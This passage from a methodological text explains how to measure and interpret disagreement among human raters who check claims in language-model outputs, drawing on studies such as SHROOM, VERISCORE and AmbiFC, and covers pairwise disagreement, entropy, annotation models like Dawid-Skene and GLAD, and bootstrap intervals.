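Thomson and Reiter recommend three raters per text. They tried five and found that it cost more without changing the results much. But they wanted a majority label, and measuring disagreement takes more people. Suppose that 60% or 80% of all suitable raters would call a claim correct. Small groups will often be unanimous by chance:

| Raters | Chance of unanimity if 60% would say "correct" | Chance of unanimity if 80% would say "correct" |
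|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 52% |
| 5 | 9% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11% |

With three raters, then, more than a quarter of claims as divisive as the rivets would show no disagreement at all.

SHROOM, a 2024 competition to detect invented content in model outputs, used five raters for each output. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers collected 4,000 short outputs from models that translate, paraphrase or define words. They recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The raters answered yes or no to the question "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?" The share who answered "no" became the soft label, and the majority answer became the official label.

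Raters were split on 29% to 32% of the outputs, depending on the part of the dataset. If invented content were obvious, nearly all the soft labels would lie close to 0 or 1. There were also fewer outputs at higher shares of "no" answers, so raters seldom all agreed that something was invented. Mickus and colleagues caution that a larger pool of raters might have produced fewer intermediate values.

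The disagreements in SHROOM, like those in the typhus and inference tasks, reveal little about what people cannot check, because every rater had the relevant text. "No" was the right answer both when the reference contradicted the output and when it didn't mention what the output claimed. For one disputed item, the answer depended on the meaning of "cigarette", which could cover anything that people smoke or only tobacco.

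More raters help only if they judge independently. Thomson and Reiter would ideally have had raters discuss difficult cases and reach a consensus. That makes sense for an answer key, but it would erase the disagreement that a checkability score is based on. Lewis and colleagues avoided this loss by measuring agreement on the original labels before settling the differences by majority vote or discussion.

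A newer problem is that raters may all consult the same chatbot. Kasner and colleagues expect that crowd workers may increasingly use language models to do their tasks. If five bridge raters ask the same model about the rivets, they may agree because they all repeated its answer, not because each of them checked.

Screening removes careless people. Of the 18 who tried Thomson and Reiter's qualifying test, ten made no effort and four found fewer than the required 70% of known errors. Only 50 of the 230 people who took Kasner and colleagues' test passed. But the scores then reflect what the people who passed can check, which may be more than an ordinary user can.

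### Time, sources and a record of both

Studies differ widely in how long their raters spend. Thomson and Reiter based their pay on 25 minutes for a report of about 289 words. Kasner and colleagues' crowd workers took a little over two minutes for texts of about 118 words, roughly a fifth as long per word. In SHROOM, a notice every 60 seconds told raters how long they had spent on an item. The five fastest finished all 20 of their items in under three and a half minutes, or about ten seconds each. Mickus and colleagues reviewed these raters' labels and judged them sound, meaning that they could reconstruct a reason for each label, but this doesn't establish how carefully the raters had checked.

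Whether raters can check a claim depends on how much time they have, so every rater should have the same time limit for each claim. Raters who reach the limit should be able to answer "ran out of time". A large number of these answers suggests that the evidence exists but takes longer to find, whereas "looked and found nothing" suggests that the source doesn't contain it.

Researchers must also choose whether to give all raters the same sources. Thomson and Reiter let raters use any website or tool they liked, because they cared about what had really happened in the games. This is realistic, but two raters may disagree because they read different pages. If all raters use the same fixed source, a researcher can check afterwards whether it supports or contradicts the claim.

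Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 successor to SHROOM, shows how hard it is to interpret disagreement between raters who may have read different things. Raters marked false or unsupported spans in language models' answers to questions in 14 languages. A span's soft label was the share of raters who marked it, and a span that more than half of them marked also received a hard label. The organisers named high disagreement over the spans as one of the main challenges.

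One competing team, Huang, He and colleagues (2025), relabelled the English validation set themselves in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. Their marks overlapped with the official hard labels by 0.43 on average, with individuals ranging from 0.37 to 0.48. The team's best automatic system reached 0.57. Huang and colleagues suspected that their own agreement was lower because they lacked the exact reference texts and perhaps followed different guidelines.

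If missing references were the cause, the result would support the hypothesis that people's labels diverge when they can't check. One of the team's experiments fits this explanation. When a system built on the small model GPT-4o-mini received text from a web search, its overlap on the same validation set rose from 0.41 to 0.55. But that experiment tested a language model rather than people, and the team's members also agreed poorly with one another. Different boundaries could also explain much of the gap, since two raters who object to the same rivet count can overlap by only 0.46.

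A record of what each rater read would help distinguish these explanations. The rating software can log which pages a rater opened and for how long, and the rater can paste in the passage that settled the claim. If two raters disagree after reading the same decisive passage, they probably differ over its meaning. If neither found such a passage, they were probably guessing. However, raters who know they must produce a passage are likely to search harder than usual, so the ratings would overstate how much checking raters do without that requirement.

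### A specimen rating form

The form below combines these choices for the rivet claim. The last column shows what Rater 2, who marked the sentence "incorrect", might have entered. Raters see the model's whole answer beside the form, with the relevant words highlighted. They must complete every field except the passage and the comment, and they can't see anyone else's entries.

| Field | What the rater sees | Rater 2's entry |
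|---|---|---|
| Claim | The builders of the Forth Bridge used about 6.5 million rivets. | |
| Is the claim suitable for checking? | yes / unclear / an opinion / misstates the model's answer | yes |
| Source and time | the encyclopedia entry; two minutes; no other websites or chatbots | (automatic log) entry open for 74 seconds |
| What did you find in the source? | support / contradiction / looked and found nothing that settles it / ran out of time / did not look | looked and found nothing that settles it |
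| Passage that settles the claim | space to paste text | (blank) |
| Did you already know the answer? | yes / no | no |
| Your best judgment, even if you have to guess | correct / incorrect | incorrect |
| How sure are you? | a scale from guessing to certain | guessing |
| Comment | free text | The number sounds too high. |

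## Turning ratings into a disagreement score

After five raters complete the form for the rivet claim, a researcher has five best judgments and five reports of what the raters found. To compare that claim with hundreds of others, the researcher has to turn the forms into numbers.

### Pairwise disagreement and entropy

The simplest disagreement score is the share of pairs of raters who chose different labels. Five raters make ten pairs. If three say "correct" and two say "incorrect", six of the ten pairs disagree, so the score is 0.6. In general, if n raters label a span and n_k of them choose label k, the pairwise disagreement is

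d = 1 − Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

This estimates the chance that two raters picked at random from the same pool would disagree about the span.

The other common score is entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict a rater's label. If p_k is the share of raters who chose label k, then

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

and the unit is the bit. A label as unpredictable as a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a label that everyone chooses has an entropy of zero.

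| Labels from five raters | Split | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy (bits) | Share "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct | 5-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 correct, 1 incorrect | 4-1 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 3 correct, 2 incorrect | 3-2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 2 correct, 2 incorrect, 1 cannot tell | 2-2-1 | 0.8 | 1.52 | 0.2 |
| 5 cannot tell | 5-0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two labels and the same number of raters for every span, the two scores always rank spans in the same order. But pairwise disagreement is easier to explain and works better when there are few raters.

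### Why abstentions need their own number

Five answers of "cannot tell" score zero on both measures, the same as five answers of "correct". Treating "cannot tell" as one more label can also raise the score. In the 2-2-1 row, eight of the ten pairs differ, but only four of them pair "correct" with "incorrect". The other four pair "cannot tell" with one of those two labels. A single "cannot tell" among four answers of "correct" gives 0.4, the same as a single "incorrect", although only the rater who answered "incorrect" contradicted the others.

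The abstention share should therefore stay separate from the disagreement score. The two-question form lets the researcher compute disagreement from the best judgments, which every rater has to give, and the abstention share from raters' reports of what they found. "Looked and found nothing" and "ran out of time" count as abstentions, but "did not look" doesn't, because it gives no information about the source.

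If a form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", no later analysis can recover the share of raters who would have abstained. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for raters who compare two outputs, and the same mathematics applies to any choice between two labels. They assume that raters who have no answer toss a fair coin when the form makes them choose. An even split would then look the same whether every rater wavered from one moment to the next, the raters formed two firm camps, or nobody had an answer.

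Their result also limits how many raters could have no answer when the split is less even. Suppose 60% of a very large group of raters accept the rivet claim. The share with no answer could be anything from 0 to 80%, because if 20% believed the claim and the other 80% tossed fair coins, 60% would still accept it. If every rater accepted the claim, the share with no answer would have to be zero. This assumes that raters with no answer are equally likely to accept or reject. Raters who share a habit of accepting could all be guessing and still agree.

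Saravanan and colleagues show that two additions to the form resolve the ambiguity. An option to abstain reveals the share of raters who have no answer. Asking the same raters again reveals how much of the disagreement is stable, since raters with firm views repeat their answers, while those who guess at random contradict themselves half the time. They tested the method only on simulated data, and real raters may remember their first answer. A stable answer may also be uninformed, since a rater who distrusts large numbers would reject the rivet count both times without checking it.

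### Agreement coefficients

Researchers usually report agreement with a coefficient that corrects for chance. The best known are Cohen's kappa, for two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, for any number. Kappa is

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e),

where A_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree and A_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Alpha is

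α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement within items and D_e is the disagreement between labels paired at random from the whole dataset. In both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Neither coefficient can score a single span, because the correction for chance comes from all the other spans. If the dataset contains only the rivet claim, any random pair of labels is a pair for that claim, so D_o and D_e are equal and alpha is 0 whether the split is 4-1 or 3-2. If all five raters agree, D_o and D_e are both zero and alpha is undefined. Kappa fails in the same way.

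The four bridge sentences show how much the rest of the dataset affects alpha. Three have no disagreement and the rivet sentence has 0.6, so D_o is 0.15. Of the 20 labels, 18 are "correct", which makes D_e only 0.19 and alpha 0.21. If the model had written "1910" and all five raters had rejected it, every sentence would have the same pairwise disagreement as before. But 13 labels would be "correct" and 7 "incorrect", so D_e would rise to 0.48 and alpha to 0.69.

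*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) lists this sensitivity to lopsided labels among the known weaknesses of such coefficients. Another weakness it lists is that the coefficients count raters' shared mistakes as agreement. A coefficient can still help a project leader judge whether revised guidelines have made raters more consistent, provided the mix of items stays the same.

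### What a few raters can show

Small groups are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of all suitable raters would accept a span, n raters all agree with probability 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ, which is 52% for three raters, 33% for five and 11% for ten. The same assumption gives the average score that a group of each size would produce:

| Raters | Average pairwise disagreement | Average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
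| 3 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| the whole pool | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Pairwise disagreement is right on average at every group size, whereas entropy is too low in small groups. But the pairwise score for a single span can still be imprecise. With five raters and two labels, the only possible scores are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so a span whose true score is 0.32 can't receive it.

This makes it hard to rank individual spans. If 90% of the pool would accept one span and 60% would accept another, then with five raters each, the more divisive span scores higher 73% of the time, ties 21% of the time, and scores lower 6% of the time. Unanimity is also weaker evidence of agreement in the pool than it looks. Five raters will all accept a span that only 55% of the pool would accept about one time in twenty. By the same one-in-twenty standard, it takes 20 unanimous raters to rule out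 an acceptance rate below 86%.

Entropy calculated from a small number of ratings is too low on average, by approximately (K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of labels in use and n is the number of raters. For two labels and five raters, this is 0.14 bits. The Miller-Madow correction adds this amount back, counting only the labels that actually appeared. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applies it to sets of five answers sampled from a language model, which is the same sample size as five raters. The correction helps little with a checkability score. It adds nothing to a unanimous span, where the raters' disagreement has been missed, and it raises a 3-2 split to 1.12 bits, although two labels can never have more than one bit of entropy.

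The bias is far worse when there are many labels. In a simulation for *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, three raters chose among seven equally likely labels. The true entropy was 2.81 bits, and the uncorrected estimate fell short by 1.50 bits on average. Miller-Madow still fell short by 1.12 bits, and NSB, a Bayesian estimator often used for small samples, by 0.79. On real data, the paper treats the uncorrected estimate as the lower end of a range and NSB as the upper end. It places a third estimate between them, which uses label patterns common across the whole dataset to fill in items with only three ratings.

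*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a proof that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in every case, and warns that estimators with little bias can vary a lot from sample to sample. Its method estimates the total probability of labels that haven't appeared. The method did especially well where the possible labels outnumbered the observations, as when an ecologist catches ten insects in a forest with fifty species. A rating form has a short, known list of labels, so methods of this kind can mislead. A classic estimate of the unseen probability is the share of observations whose label occurred exactly once. For a 4-1 split, it assigns 20% to unseen labels, even if the form had only two options and raters used both. Pairwise disagreement avoids this problem because it doesn't require an estimate of unseen labels.

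Adding raters improves the score more than any correction does. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, took 3,113 inference items with 100 labels each and trained language models on labels from 3 to 100 raters per item. About ten raters per item gave most of the possible improvement in predicting the share of people who chose each label. Learning which items divided people most took 20 to 50 raters. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ in other tasks. A raw score for one span may well need more raters, because the models could also learn from similar items. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far raters split into opposed camps, also found little gain in reliability beyond about 20 raters per item.

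Few projects can pay 20 people to check every sentence. A cheaper plan is to have five raters label everything and then send a random sample of spans to 15 more, which would show how closely the five-rater scores match the scores from all 20.

### Separating the rater from the span

A raw disagreement score depends on both the span and the habits of the people who rated it. Statistical models can estimate the two effects together, and some include a term called "item difficulty", which sounds a lot like uncheckability.

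The oldest of them in wide use has no such term. It comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate the error rates of people recording patients' details when nobody knew the true answers. From a table of who gave which label to which item, the model estimates the probability of each possible true label for each item and, for each rater, the probability of every label given every true label. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's errors from that guess, uses the errors to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

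For the rivets, the model would output a misleadingly high probability. Suppose it has learned from other sentences that Raters 1, 3 and 4 each accept 90% of true sentences and 30% of false ones. An acceptance from any of them then triples the odds that a sentence is true. Raters 2 and 5 reject 60% of sentences whether they are true or false, so their labels don't change the odds. Starting from even odds, three acceptances give 27 to 1, or a 96% probability that the bridge has about 6.5 million rivets. But the model estimated those three raters' accuracy from sentences that the encyclopedia entry covers. They were guessing about the rivets, and the model cannot represent a rater who is usually accurate but has no information about a particular sentence.

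Fitting the model to few ratings can make this worse. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for such models, notes that the original method often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If a rater seems never to have accepted a false sentence, the model treats the next sentence that rater marks "correct" as true, whatever the other raters said. The package therefore uses Bayesian fitting by default, which keeps the estimates away from such extremes.

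Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, show that a model of real ratings needs an item term. They used about 4,000 dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early decay. They fitted 18 models to the ratings, simulated new ratings from each model, and compared them with the real ones. Dawid and Skene's model reproduced how often each dentist reported decay, but not how votes for decay were distributed across the X-rays, and it predicted less agreement than the dentists showed. Only models with a difficulty term for each X-ray passed the comparison.

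GLAD is a simple model with such a term. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, designed it for labelling images. It needs the same table of labels as Dawid and Skene's model, and it returns a probable true label for each item, an ability α for each rater and a difficulty 1/β for each item. The probability that a rater labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

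A rater with α = 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with β = 2 and 55% of the time on an item with β = 0.1. As difficulty grows without limit, even the best rater's accuracy falls toward 50%.

That limit fits the rivet sentence well, since even a skilled rater can't check a number that the source lacks. But GLAD can only infer difficulty from the labels. If five raters guess and all accept a sentence, GLAD will classify it as easy. A sentence whose vague wording divides good raters will look difficult even if the evidence is on the page.

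"Difficulty" also means different things in different models. Han and colleagues subtract it from the rater's ability and add two more item terms, one for how easily raters can guess the answer and one for how sharply the item separates good raters from poor ones. Without the guessing term, extreme difficulty in their model means that raters are almost always wrong, as they might be about a common misconception. An uncheckable sentence could appear in this model as a hard item with a 50% chance of a lucky guess, or as an item that barely separates good raters from poor ones, so a researcher who looked only at difficulty could miss it.

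Paun and colleagues compared six models and reached a similar conclusion. They caution that the difficulty term alone doesn't mark an item as hard, and that researchers have not agreed on an independent measure to check it against. One of their four datasets was too sparse to estimate item difficulties, although it averaged seven labels per item. Half of its raters had labelled 13 items or fewer, which leaves little basis for telling a hard item from a poor rater.

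*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model designed to keep real differences between groups of raters while discarding careless labels. The model takes the labels and each rater's group, and it returns a separate true label for each group and a competence score for each rater. The paper tested it on 150 simulated raters in a majority and a minority group, with five labels per item. NUTMEG's competence scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an earlier model that assumes each item has the same true label for everyone.

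NUTMEG does not model item difficulty. It assumes that every group has an answer to every item, and that anyone in the group who tries will give it. It treats any other label as what Ivey and colleagues call spam, whatever the cause. Honest raters who guessed differently about the rivets would therefore get lower competence scores, and the sentence would still receive a definite label. The groups could still be useful if a researcher defined them by source. If raters using an engineering history reject a sentence that raters using the encyclopedia entry accept, the groups' separate labels would show the disagreement.

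The most general of these models is the framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. It writes the chance that rater i labels item j correctly on occasion t as

Φ(μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt),

where Φ turns any number into a probability. The term μ_j stands for the item's true label, β_j for its difficulty, ρ_i for the rater's lasting habits and σ_ijt for passing lapses such as tiredness. A further term, δ_ij, allows a rater to have a stable reading of the item that differs from other people's. Since μ_j and β_j both belong to the item, ratings alone can't pull them apart, and the models that the researchers actually fitted have a single item term.

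The framework mainly estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from each source. To estimate every source, it needs raters who label the same items, preferably more than once. In the inference data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four people judged one another's labels and reasons. Of the variation that the statistical model assigned to a source, about 40% came from differences between items and about half from differences in the judges' strictness. These shares are rough because there were only four judges.

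The item's share also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, items differed in difficulty (a standard deviation of 0.74) much more than raters differed from each other (0.30). When an error meant rejecting one's own earlier label, the same items hardly differed in difficulty (0.05), while raters differed a lot (1.19).

The framework's item term can't be treated as a measure of uncheckability either. In the framework's example, two raters mark a false claim about coffee and depression "unverifiable", and the framework counts both answers as errors caused by the item's difficulty. But if the raters had no way to check the claim, "unverifiable" was the most accurate answer they could give. The item term also includes ambiguity. In the inference data, the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items, but the researchers defined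 ambiguity from the pattern of labels, so part of that effect comes from the definition.

For a checkability score, these models are best used to adjust for raters' habits. A high item term then means that raters had more trouble with the span than their habits would predict, but it does not show that the evidence was unavailable to them.

### Intervals for a set of outputs

A developer will often want an average over many spans, such as the mean disagreement in a model's answers about engineering, with an uncertainty interval. The usual formula for the interval assumes that spans are independent, but spans from the same output aren't, because they share a topic, a source and often the same five raters. If the encyclopedia entry has little detail, it will affect the scores of several sentences at once.

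Suppose there are 40 outputs of five spans each. In half of the outputs every span has a 4-1 split, and in the other half every span is unanimous, so the mean disagreement is 0.2. Treating the 200 spans as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.23. But all five spans in an output have the same score, so there are only 40 independent observations, and the correct interval is 0.14 to 0.26.

Real outputs fall somewhere between these extremes. Resampling whole outputs, a form of the bootstrap, gives a suitable interval without a formula for the correlation:

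1. Draw 40 outputs at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every span and every label of each output drawn, and compute the mean disagreement over all of those spans.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results and take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The same steps work for the mean abstention share, or for the difference in disagreement between two kinds of span.

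Resampling can't correct a biased score. The simulations in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings* included 100 datasets in which the true share of labels that differ from an item's most common label was known. Estimates of this share from small groups of raters tend to be too low, as do estimates of entropy. With three or five raters per item, the 95% interval around the uncorrected estimate missed the true value in all 100 datasets. The intervals were narrow because each dataset had 2,000 items, but they were centred on the wrong value. Mean pairwise disagreement doesn't have this bias, which is another reason to prefer it.

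Resampling outputs also does not account for the choice of raters. If the same five people labelled everything, the interval describes only how those five would rate new outputs. To generalize to other raters, the researcher needs a larger pool, with different people rating different outputs, and has to resample the raters as well.

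## Separating uncheckable content from other causes of disagreement

A high disagreement score shows that raters differed over a span, but not why. Five raters might disagree about the rivet count because the encyclopedia entry doesn't give one, because two of them misread the sentence, or because they differ on how close to 6.5 million the count has to be. The sentence is uncheckable only in the first case. A developer who can't tell these cases apart might pay an expert to research a claim that only needed clearer wording.

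### Evidence that hard-to-check claims divide raters

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had three raters check 320 claims from language models' answers against Google search results. For each claim, raters saw up to ten results, each with a title, link and short excerpt, and chose "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive". All three raters judged the same 50 claims, and each judged another 90 alone.

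The three raters agreed fully on 41 of the 50 shared claims (82%). Song and colleagues inspected the other nine and found four causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Example of a claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's mistake | Luis Guillermo Rivera has written literary criticism. | One rater accepted a search result about a different writer, Guillermo Sucre. |
| Ambiguous wording | Traits that can be chosen include eye colour and intelligence. | One rater objected that the results said only that parents "could" choose traits in theory. |
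| A long, complex claim | Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. | The parts depend on each other, and all three raters gave different labels. |
| Indirect evidence | The disposal of radioactive waste is aimed at ensuring public health. | A result mentioned protecting the population from releases, and one rater didn't connect this with public health. |

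Claim length and indirect evidence fit the hypothesis because both make a claim harder to settle in the time available, but mistakes and ambiguous wording do not fit it. Song and colleagues don't say how many of the nine claims each cause explains, and nine claims are too few to generalise from.

The 41 claims on which the raters agreed are more revealing. All three raters marked 15 of them "inconclusive". Some were too general to check, such as "Martha had passed away", a remark that a wooden spoon leaves a small gap between itself and the pot, and a reference to an unnamed 2019 review of research on nicotine. For others, the search results left out part of the claim. For example, one result hinted that Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab existed, but none described its claimed intention to create positive behaviour change.

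Disagreement would therefore have been a poor guide to what these raters couldn't check. All 15 claims have a disagreement score of 0, and only their abstention share of 1 sets them apart. The raters might have split if they had been forced to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", but Song and colleagues didn't test that.

A little more searching also did not settle most of the inconclusive claims that were rechecked. Of the 320 claims, 42% were inconclusive. Song and colleagues picked 15 of these at random, opened the full web pages and searched further. They confirmed one claim, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to check and could not resolve the remaining 11.

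Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed a much larger set of ratings, in which 186 physicians judged whether language models' answers to medical questions met written criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For some questions, physicians had separately recorded whether there was uncertainty and what kind. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement (odds ratio 2.55). Medical uncertainty, where the field has no settled answer, made no difference (odds ratio 1.01).

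This supports only part of the hypothesis. Physicians disagreed more often when a question lacked information, but not when medicine had no answer to check against. However, they were judging whether answers met criteria rather than whether claims were true, and they may easily agree that an answer acknowledges uncertainty. HealthBench also puts missing context and ambiguous phrasing in one category, so the doubled odds of disagreement could come mostly from ambiguity. Even this category explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

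### How often other causes occur

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sorted possible causes of disagreement into ten categories. Their main sample was 450 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 raters had judged whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither. The table shows how many pairs they found each cause in, and how often at least 80 of the 100 raters agreed anyway. Some pairs had more than one cause.

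| What raters could disagree about | Where the problem lies | Pairs | At least 80% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something likely but unstated counts as true | meaning | 165 | 13% |
| What a word means or covers | meaning | 124 | 18% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | instructions | 75 | 15% |
| Whether to overlook a small added detail | rater behaviour | 51 | 25% |
| Whether a suggestion counts as a statement | meaning | 24 | 13% |
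| What a typo or fragment was meant to say | meaning | 22 | 23% |
| How a question can be true or false | instructions | 15 | 20% |
| Whether something taken for granted counts as stated | meaning | 12 | 0% |
| Which point in time to consider | instructions | 12 | 25% |
| Whether similar wording is enough | rater behaviour | 8 | 0% |

The sample contained only pairs that had already divided an earlier group of raters three to two, so these numbers don't measure how common the causes are in general. The last column shows that raters often agree even when a possible cause of disagreement is present. A researcher who finds a vague word in a contested span therefore can't assume that the word caused the split.

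The most common category is also the closest to uncheckable content. In one pair, someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it" and Sir James nods. When 100 raters were asked whether Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 said yes, 35 said the text doesn't settle it and 2 said no. Jiang and de Marneffe distinguish this uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about how to read a sentence. Raters can understand the nod in the same way and still be unsure what Sir James thinks, just as they can understand the rivet claim and be unsure whether it's true. When a sentence has two readings, raters may each be certain of their answer and still disagree.

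Both kinds of uncertainty also appear when people check facts. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024), in *AMBIFC*, turned real yes-or-no search questions into claims and had raters compare them with Wikipedia passages. They examined 384 of these comparisons for features that might explain disagreement. Agreement fell most when the claim was vague or left out a necessary detail (underspecification), or when the passage made the claim likely without stating it. Together with a few other features, these explained 37% of the variation in agreement.

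The claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" is an example of underspecification because it names no country. According to the passage that raters compared it with, keeping skunks is legal in Britain. Five raters said that the passage refuted the claim, one said that it supported the claim, and one said that it did neither.

Claim length had no significant effect, which seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding about long claims. But claims based on search questions are short, so few could have been as complicated as the one about Chuck Norris.

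Glockner and colleagues also found that raters who reached different verdicts often relied on different sentences. In a heavily contested part of the data, agreement about which sentences counted as evidence was 0.26 among all raters of a passage, but 0.57 among those who reached the same verdict. This is another reason to record which sentences each rater relied on.

Even experts with good sources can disagree about how to apply their instructions. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged claims from AI models' answers about the news. They could consult outside sources, yet their agreement on the test set was only 0.39. Wilde and colleagues read the experts' reasons and traced most of the disagreement to how strictly each expert applied the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council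 has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on how much support "most" requires.

Missing evidence should have caused little of this disagreement. Experts were instructed to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and "true" otherwise, so those who found no evidence should all have answered "true".

Taste matters most when raters compare whole answers. Zhang and colleagues found split preferences in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. They read samples of these splits and identified ten causes, of which several could apply to the same split:

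| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |
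| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Two raters can disagree about whether a model should have refused, or which refusal was more polite, without disagreeing about any fact. Pairs of refusals were a factor in a fifth of the disagreements in MultiPref but none of those in HelpSteer2.

Other causes of disagreement lie in the raters. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works and divide the causes into data, task and rater factors. The rater factors include values, which particularly affect judgments of offensiveness, and knowledge. For example, members of a community label gang-related language differently from academic raters. Inconsistency is another rater factor. In one study they cite of four language tasks, raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time.

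The effect of raters' habits varies a lot between projects. Differences in leniency between HealthBench's physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. But raters' stable tendencies and consistent alignments between raters dominated the disagreement in the inference data that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* analysed.

Xu and Jurgens separate systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation. Uncheckable content can produce either, since some raters may guess at random while others always distrust large numbers. Researchers therefore can't infer carelessness from random-looking labels or good reasons from a stable split.

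### Removing one cause at a time

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, say that there is no established method for separating disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by instructions or raters. But a researcher can remove one possible cause, leave everything else alone and see whether people still disagree:

| Suspected cause | Change |
|---|---|
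| Slips | The same raters judge the same span again. |
| Ambiguous wording | New raters judge a version with only one reading. |
| Unclear instructions | New raters get a clearer rule. |
| Evidence out of reach | New raters get a better source and more time. |

The researcher also needs a control group of new raters who judge the original span under the original conditions. Without one, even a change with no effect would seem to reduce disagreement, because spans chosen for their high scores tend to score lower when new raters judge them. Suppose 80% of all suitable raters would accept a span, which gives it a true disagreement score of 0.32. Five raters will still split three to two about 26% of the time, for a score of 0.6. If the researcher chooses the span because of that score, the next five raters will disagree less on average.

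In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study of inference labels, raters judged their own work a second time. In one item, the text said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted insert. One rater had marked "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5" as following from this, but later rejected their own reason for that label. Corrections like this made the raters agree more. However, raters saw everyone's reasons in the second round, so some may have changed their minds because of another person's argument. To test for slips alone, a researcher should show raters only the original span and wait long enough for them to forget their first answer.

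If raters disagree less when they rate a span again, that suggests some of their first labels were slips. It doesn't show that the span is checkable, because raters may have looked up the answer in the meantime. If many raters change their labels but still disagree about as much as before, they were probably guessing.

The best example of rewording is *DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025), which used claims from AmbiFC, mostly ones with very high disagreement. A rater labeled each claim and rewrote it so that the passage clearly supported it. A second rater then judged the new version and revised it again if necessary. This continued until a rater marked the claim "supported" or it had been revised three times. One edit was enough for about half of the claims. For example, "The king of Cambodia does have power" became a claim that the king has no political power but has had influence.

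Missing evidence was also common among these contested claims. Of the 1,501 items in the finished dataset, 403 were classed as ambiguous and 562 as "unsubstantiated", meaning the passage didn't answer the question. This partly supports treating disagreement as a sign of uncheckable content. But Staliūnaitė and Vlachos also classed claims as unsubstantiated if three revisions failed to produce agreement, so some of the 562 may have been claims that remained ambiguous after revision.

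Rewriting a claim to fit the evidence can reduce disagreement by changing what the claim is about. One claim was that nobody died when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. The passage had no information on deaths from the collapse, but it included the death toll of a related blizzard, 145 people. A revision that gives the blizzard's death toll would be well supported but would no longer answer the question. Revisions also lengthened the average claim from 12.6 words to 18.6, and the added detail may have helped raters find the relevant evidence.

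To test whether ambiguous wording causes disagreement, someone who hasn't seen the evidence should write out the claim's possible readings, and someone else should confirm that the original could mean each of them. The researcher shouldn't rely on raters to report ambiguity, since Glockner and colleagues suggest that raters often don't notice other readings. If raters disagree less when given a specific reading, the original wording probably caused some of the disagreement. But that result applies only to the reading tested, and another reading of the same claim may still be uncheckable.

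In one *NewsBench* task, experts sorted cited sources into six types, such as "scholarly" and "journalistic". Agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after Wilde and colleagues refined the guidelines. Other experts who hadn't helped develop the guidelines then reached 0.83 on new citations. This suggests that the guidelines themselves helped, not just the first group's practice.

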